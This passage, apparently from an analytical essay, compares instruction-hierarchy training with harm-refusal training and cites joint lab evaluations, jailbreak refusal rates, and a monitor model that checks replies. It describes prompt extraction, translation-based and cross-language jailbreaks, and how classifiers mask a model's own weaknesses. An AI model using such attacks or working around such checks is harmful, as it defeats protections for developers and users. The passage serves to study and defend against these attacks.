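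Private details look sensitive even without a rule, but a random code doesn't, so it might lose more of its protection with tools than these details did. These tests also differ from an extraction attack because the user wanted the model to send the information to someone else, not reveal it to the user.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Claude 4 was strong at resisting prompt extraction, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better against jailbreaks, according to Chronist's *Key Findings from Anthropic × OpenAI Joint Safety Evaluation*. If one general ability produced both behaviors, the same models should have led on both. But scoring errors affected the jailbreak results, so this is weak evidence that the two behaviors develop separately.

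### The case for each side

Hierarchy training generalizes more widely. Training on a few families of simple tasks improved the handling of passwords, injected commands and written safety policies, and if the model has learned the rule, it needs no new training to protect a new secret. Progress on handling harmful requests can be much narrower. Grok 4.5, for example, improved only on biological requests in FAR.AI's tests.

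Training to refuse harmful requests generalizes better when a model fails to detect that two instructions conflict, as may happen when a user asks it to translate the system prompt. If a user asks for a weapon recipe in French, the model can still detect the danger from the request itself, without relying on an instruction that may be many messages back.

A defender of hierarchy training could reply that translation is another kind of attack to add to the training data, and the newer GPT models' results in the Nevan audit support this. The same could be said of harm refusal in Yoruba. The behavior that generalizes better is the one that needs fewer such additions before it holds up against attacks nobody thought to include. For older and smaller models, the tool-use results suggest that this is harm refusal. For the newest commercial models, no published test changes the language, task and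 conversation length in the same way for both behaviors.

### How much comes from classifiers

Classifiers can make a model's refusal of harmful requests look more general than it is. A classifier that recognizes a biological procedure in any language will block it even if the model would have written it, and an outsider sees only that the product didn't answer.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests measure the model alone, without the production classifiers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks and Astra refused 91.5%. FAR.AI tested Sol as a complete product and found no universal jailbreak for cyber requests or any other subject. The two tests used different attacks and definitions of success, but since Sol alone did not refuse 41% of the hard requests in OpenAI's test, the surrounding safeguards probably account for much of the product's resistance to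 jailbreaks.

A second model can also enforce secrecy by checking the first model's replies. In their experiment with paid attackers, Guo and colleagues used a copy of the trained model to read the whole conversation, including the developer's instructions, and judge whether each reply broke the hierarchy. Because the checker reads the instructions, it can protect a different secret in every product. But when they tried the same kind of check on their fixed tests, it added little to the trained model's robustness and lowered its general performance.
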